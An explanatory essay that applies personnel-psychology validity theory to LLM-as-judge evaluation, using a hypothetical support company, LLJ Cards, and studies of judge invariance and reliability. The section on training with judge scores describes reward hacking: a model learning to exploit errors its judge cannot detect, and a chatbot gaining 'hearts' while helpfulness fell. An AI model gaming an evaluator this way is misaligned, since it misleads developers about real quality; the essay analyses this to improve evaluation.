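Chehbouni and colleagues propose LLJ Cards (LLJ stands for "LLM as judge"), a set of 45 questions for anyone who builds or uses an AI judge. Five cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the judge's model and prompt, the trial phase and the final evaluation. Much of the content resembles the personnel psychologists' advice. Users have to define what they want to evaluate before they choose a tool, and they should not design the study around what the judge can do. They also describe the intended audience, the known risks and the consequences of a wrong result. Chehbouni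 and colleagues object to the common assumption that a judge validated in one setting needs no new validation in another.

The cards require less detail about the criterion in the psychologists' sense. The card on "evaluation criteria" covers the qualities that the judge scores, such as coherence, so its question about what the criteria miss is about gaps in the rubric. A separate question covers how users evaluate the judge and with which metrics or benchmarks, and others cover validity and limitations. No question directly covers whether the human raters had seen the judge's scores, or what the reference metric leaves out.

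An example in LLJ Cards shows why such a question would help. Researchers often evaluate summaries of customers' opinions against the star ratings of product reviews. A customer who loves a camera but hates its battery gives a single rating, which can't express both opinions. In the psychologists' terms, the rating is a deficient criterion. A developer could add a few questions to the cards about each reference metric's relevance, its likely contaminants and whether its raters worked blind.

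The cards also recommend a trial on a random sample of cases and on cases chosen for their difficulty. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the developer should report the two groups separately because the mix of cases affects the correlation.

### The customer-support company chooses its criteria

This table compares the support company's four candidates. Its entries illustrate the reasoning and are not findings about a real company. "Too high" and "too low" mean that a judge's observed validity is above or below its true validity.

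| Criterion | Deficiency | Contamination | Likely direction of error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Misses fixes that fail later and customers who don't vote | Friendliness, anger about prices | Too high for judges that reward friendliness, too low for judges that recognise lasting fixes | Measure friendliness, report results with and without it, and call some customers who didn't vote |
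| Blind expert rating | Misses whether the customer could follow the advice and whether it lasted | The expert's preference for thorough, technical answers | Too high for judges with the same preference, too low for judges that value simple instructions | Have two experts rate the same answers, and compare their ratings with reopened tickets |
| Ticket reopened within 30 days | Misses customers who give up and faults that return later | Difficulty of the problem, new faults, help from human agents | Too high if the judge mainly recognises easy problems, too low if agents act on its low scores | Compare tickets of the same type, hide the scores from agents, and call some customers whose tickets stayed closed |
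| Second model's score | Misses everything that happens after the chat | Errors and preferences that the two models share | Usually too high, especially for related models | Have experts review answers on which the two models agree as well as those on which they disagree |

Suppose the company wants a judge to choose between possible answers before the customer sees them. Reopened tickets are the most relevant of the four criteria, because they show whether at least some fixes lasted. The company could make them its main criterion and have experts rate a few hundred answers without seeing the judge's scores. The experts can explain why an answer failed, which isn't clear from a reopened ticket alone. Votes would be useful for daily monitoring if they predict reopened tickets. The second model's scores are the least independent evidence, but they could help find doubtful answers for the experts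 to review.

The company shouldn't compare validity coefficients for different criteria directly. If customers reopen 10% of tickets and the judge's scores follow a normal distribution, even a judge that scored every reopened ticket below every other ticket would reach a correlation of only about .58. If 70% of votes are thumbs-up, the limit is about .76. A coefficient of .25 for reopened tickets and one of .33 for votes are therefore both about 43% of their limits. Comparing two judges on the same criterion and the same tickets avoids this problem.

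The company could report the results to the judge's users in an expectancy table. The National Research Council uses these tables to show how likely people with a given test score are to reach a given level of performance. The company's table might show that customers reopened 22% of tickets when the answer scored 1 to 4, 10% when it scored 5 to 7, and 4% when it scored 8 to 10. A manager can then see how many bad answers a pass mark of 8 would still let through, which is hard to tell from a correlation.

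The criteria may still favour different judges. If one judge does better on votes and the second model's scores, and another does better on reopened tickets and expert ratings, the company has good reason to choose the second judge. The choice is harder if one judge does better on expert ratings and the other on reopened tickets. The company could then call customers who received the kind of answer on which the two judges disagree most. It might find that the experts' favourite answers were correct but too technical for many customers to follow. In that case it would have to add to its job analysis that a good answer is one the customer can use.

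## Where the comparison with hiring holds and where it fails

The support company can check thumbs-up votes against reopened tickets, and reopened tickets against calls to customers. But the calls can mislead too, because customers may be polite on the phone or unaware that the fault will return. If every criterion needs a better one to validate it, the checking never ends. Psychologists have a good answer to this problem, and it largely carries over to AI judges. The comparison with hiring is weaker where developers train models on a judge's scores, and where they borrow reliability statistics without asking what those statistics measure.

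### What validates the criterion

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl use another psychologist's phrase, "infinite frustration", to describe tracing every criterion back to a more ultimate standard. To avoid this, they propose *construct validation*. A construct is a quality that people infer because they can't observe it directly, such as anxiety. Researchers work out what their theory of the construct predicts about many other measures and test these predictions together, so no single measure has to serve as the final standard.

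In their invented example, a test supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed an exam. That result alone could mean the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and .68 with another anxiety scale, and hardly at all with career aims or social class. Ambition would not explain this pattern. Each of these measures would be a poor criterion by itself, but together they make a fairly strong case that the test measures anxiety.

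Validation also examines the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid largely because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with this rating, the test may be right.

A measure can replace the criterion that first supported it. People first had reason to trust thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and a theory of heat explained why the mercury expands. When a bath feels warmer than the thermometer reads, people now trust the thermometer.

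An AI judge might displace human raters in the same way, but agreement among judges would not be enough. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges agreed with one another more than with people, but judges that shared the same errors could do that too. The case would be much more convincing if a judge's scores were better than experts' ratings at predicting which fixes last.

Construct validation makes the regress manageable but doesn't quite end it. Researchers can adopt an interpretation that survives many tests, but they can't prove it correct. They also have to agree on what the construct means, since evidence about "aggressiveness" will do little to resolve a disagreement between someone who means only assault and someone who includes hidden hostility. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation lacks an explicit network of predictions for its constructs. But for a narrow quality such as accuracy,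 the support company could write down some predictions today. A judge's score should fall when someone inserts a false statement into an answer, and should stay the same when someone only rewords the answer.

### Edits that change the meaning and edits that don't

Chen and colleagues tested predictions of this kind with their edited scientific sentences. The quality they studied was whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" can make a claim go too far, whereas reordering its clauses should make no difference. They report two measures for each judge:

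- *Invariance*, or S, is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
- *Sensitivity*, or R, is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the judge changes its verdict.

A useful judge must score high on both S and R. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless, yet each would average .50, so Chen and colleagues keep the two measures separate.

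The researchers asked each judge for a grade and applied their own cut-off to turn grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off can make many judges more stable but less responsive, or the reverse. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used cut-offs at which every judge had an S of at least .90, which they call matched invariance.

| Judge | Stability (S) | Responsiveness (R) |
|---|---|---|
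| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .917 | .561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | .906 | .447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .968 | .408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | .958 | .309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .906 | .245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | .979 | .168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .979 | .093 |
| Average | .945 | .319 |

Even the most responsive judge missed 44% of the edits that should have changed its verdict. Larger models may do better. The matching is also rough, because S still ranges from .906 to .979. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, so its low R may partly reflect coarse grading.

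The results also show where the judges are weak, which a validity coefficient can't do. All seven responded more often to edits that made a claim cover more cases (.383 on average) than to edits that made it more forceful, such as deleting a hedge (.262).

The average S of .945 covers only changes in format, register and clause order. It leaves out the padded sentences that the annotators disagreed about, so it isn't evidence that the judges ignore length.

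When people can agree on the effect of an edit, the method could help a developer avoid a bad choice. In the earlier example of answer length, it would show that judge 2 rewards length more than accuracy.

But these tests can't replace a criterion, because they only show whether a judge responds to a change. The company still has to find out whether the change matters to customers. Deleting "may" from an answer could mislead a scientist but make no difference to someone resetting a router. Each edit also isolates one quality, while a judge choosing between real answers has to weigh accuracy against clarity and other qualities. For a quality like empathy, there may be no small edit whose effect people agree on.

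The tests still depend on people to judge what each edit changes, though comparing two nearly identical sentences is easier than rating a whole answer.

### Training a model on the judge's scores

An employer usually tests applicants without changing them, but a developer may use a judge's scores to change the model being scored. That can also change how the scores relate to quality.

Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right. The judge rejects 30 of the 40 wrong answers and approves everything else. Its verdicts correlate .80 with accuracy, and 86% of the approved answers are right. The company then trains the assistant to win the judge's approval. The assistant stops making the 30 errors the judge can detect, but 15 of those answers now contain errors the judge misses. The judge now approves all 100 answers, and 75 are right.

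The assistant has improved, but the judge's approval is now less reliable. Only 75% of approved answers are right, compared with 86% before. The correlation is now undefined because the verdicts no longer vary. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that a model may exploit whatever its judge can't distinguish, so a low R also matters for training.

Coaching and faking are milder versions of this in psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl describe experiments in which people take a test under different instructions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". If scores vary widely with the instructions, an employer can't learn much from the test about how people typically behave. For coaching, Cronbach and Meehl use Gulliksen's 1950 distinction. A test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well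 as the test score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score.

The same distinction applies to the assistant. Approvals rose by 30 and right answers by 15, so half of the gain was real. The company can see this only if it measures accuracy independently of the judge. The Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye had mostly the wrong kind of coaching, since it earned more hearts while its helpfulness score fell.

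The comparison with applicants fails because a model is coached on a larger scale and more precisely. An applicant may take a test once or twice and learn little about how the employer scores it. In training, a judge can score many thousands of a model's answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model after each batch. This can uncover weaknesses in the judge that no applicant would find, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

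Training can also shift all of a model's answers at once, whereas applicants differ in how much coaching they have had. If training with judge 2 makes every answer one standard deviation longer, the average score rises by 0.7 standard deviations with no gain in accuracy. Comparing scores before and after training would then wrongly suggest that the model had become more accurate. A developer who checks only the correlation between scores and accuracy will miss this, because it is still .40 within each version of the model.

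In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that using judges in training blurs the line between training and testing. They expect this to weaken the judges' ability to predict anything else, because developers optimise for the metric instead of the task. Their evidence includes *preference leakage*, in which a judge favours a model trained on data written by that judge or a closely related model. This makes their concern plausible, but they don't measure any judge's validity before and after such training, so it is unclear how quickly validity declines.

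A developer can measure how coaching affects its own judge's scores. It controls the coaching, which an employer usually doesn't, so it can pause training at several points and have experts rate fresh answers. If the judge's scores keep rising after the experts' ratings have levelled off, further training is probably raising the scores without improving the answers.

### What a reliability coefficient describes

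*Classical test theory* treats each score as a true value plus random error, and it provides many of the standard reliability formulas. Some need only one round of scoring and no correct answers, which makes them tempting for developers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines three statistics from this tradition and its extensions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists, deciding for each item whether the answer contained it. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known in advance, and each statistic could be computed from both Claude's verdicts and the correct ones. The table shows the results for 180 answers, using a pass mark of five items for statistics that need one.

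| Statistic | Claude's verdicts | Perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .52 | .52 |
| Dependability index | .60 | .54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | .81 | .78 |
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | .93 | 1.00 |

Claude matches a perfect marker on KR-20 and beats it on the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy. KR-20 measures how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it, or in this case, how consistently the checklist's items rank the answers. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, although it looks like a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how well an answer's pass or fail on these ten items reflects how it would do on a much larger set of possible items. These statistics can be useful for describing a checklist, but they don't measure how often the judge is wrong.

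The exact match on KR-20 is partly a coincidence. Claude got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, and if those errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged .47. But the errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which pushed KR-20 back up. In a simulation with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from .01 to .68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality.

The study used one judge and a task close to matching sentences, so its error rates may not hold for other judges or tasks. The main argument doesn't depend on those rates. With only one judge and one prompt, the data can't be used to separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers and the checklist.

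This is a serious objection to some borrowed statistics, but it leaves most of the comparison with hiring intact. It doesn't apply to a validity coefficient, which compares the judge with something outside it, or to the correlation between two supervisors' ratings, where the rater varies. Zhu recommends reporting error rates against correct labels. By that measure Claude was a lenient judge, accepting 10.4% of the items missing from an answer and rejecting only 0.1% of those present. A developer without labels can vary the wording of the judge's instructions and see how much the scores change. Repeating the same prompt would show only how random the model's output is.

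### Seeing only what the judge selected

Validity coefficients also depend on how much people or answers differ. An employer sees the job performance only of the applicants it hired, and if it hired them for their test scores, those scores will be much alike. This *range restriction* lowers the correlation. If v is the validity among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among those hired divided by that among all applicants, then:

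validity among those hired = vu/√(1 − v² + v²u²)

Suppose the validity is .50 and the employer hires the top fifth. If the scores follow a normal distribution, u is about .47 and the observed validity drops to .26. The employer might then abandon a useful test because selecting people on their scores lowered its observed validity.

Logs of AI outputs can have the same gap. If a judge picks the best of four answers and the company logs only that answer, u is about .70 in the simplest case, where all the scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. A validity of .50 would then look like .38.

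Psychologists run the formula backwards to estimate the validity among all applicants. They have to assume that test scores and performance have the same linear relationship, with the same scatter, among rejected applicants as among those hired.

Real prompts also differ in difficulty, and in Landesberg's data most of the variation in scores lay between prompts. A log with one answer per prompt preserves those differences, so the correlation may stay fairly high even though the log contains no evidence about whether the judge picked the right answer out of the four.

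Here the company has a large advantage over an employer, because it can go back to the rejected answers. It can store all four answers and later run software tests on each, or have experts rate them without knowing which one the judge chose. An employer that wanted comparable evidence would have to hire people it expected to fail, as the Army Air Force did with its trainee pilots. The company can also regenerate rejected answers it didn't keep, but storing them is safer because the model may write something different the second time or may have been replaced.

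This advantage is smaller when the criterion is what customers do. Each customer receives one answer, and nobody can observe what the same customer would have done with another. The company would have to remove any answers that might be dangerous, send some customers a randomly chosen answer from the rest, and compare the average results.

Answers are also less independent than applicants. Four hundred answers to 20 questions provide much less information than 400 applicants would, because answers to the same question have a lot in common. Zhu allowed for this by grouping the 180 answers by their 13 questions when estimating the uncertainty.

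### How much weight a criterion can bear

Salaudeen and colleagues think the weight of criterion evidence should depend on the claim. If a developer claims that one measurable result predicts another, the correlation between them is the most important evidence. For example, if scores on mathematical olympiad problems predict scores on textbook algebra, they are valid for that purpose even if nobody can define mathematical reasoning. A claim about reasoning itself requires construct validation. For either kind of claim, Salaudeen and colleagues would also check that the measurement covers the relevant material and holds in the setting where people will use it.

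Chehbouni and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the human ratings developers usually use to validate AI judges may themselves be invalid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions of the qualities being rated. A high correlation with such ratings is weak evidence for a judge, because nobody knows exactly what the ratings measured.

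These positions are compatible. If the study is sound, the support company can use a correlation to defend the claim that a judge predicts reopened tickets. The same correlation is only one piece of evidence for the claim that the judge recognises helpful answers. Chehbouni and colleagues object mostly to claims of this second kind that are based on a doubtful criterion.

The narrower claim may be enough for monitoring the company's assistant, as long as the company repeats the check from time to time. Training is different because it produces answers unlike those in the validation study. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a psychologist can predict sweaty palms from a test without knowing what the test measures, but has to understand the underlying quality to predict behaviour in new situations. A company that plans to train on a judge's scores therefore needs to know why they predict reopened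 tickets. Training may help customers if the judge mainly gives high scores to clear instructions, but if the high scores mainly go to answers to easy questions, they may be nearly useless for training even though they predicted reopened tickets well.
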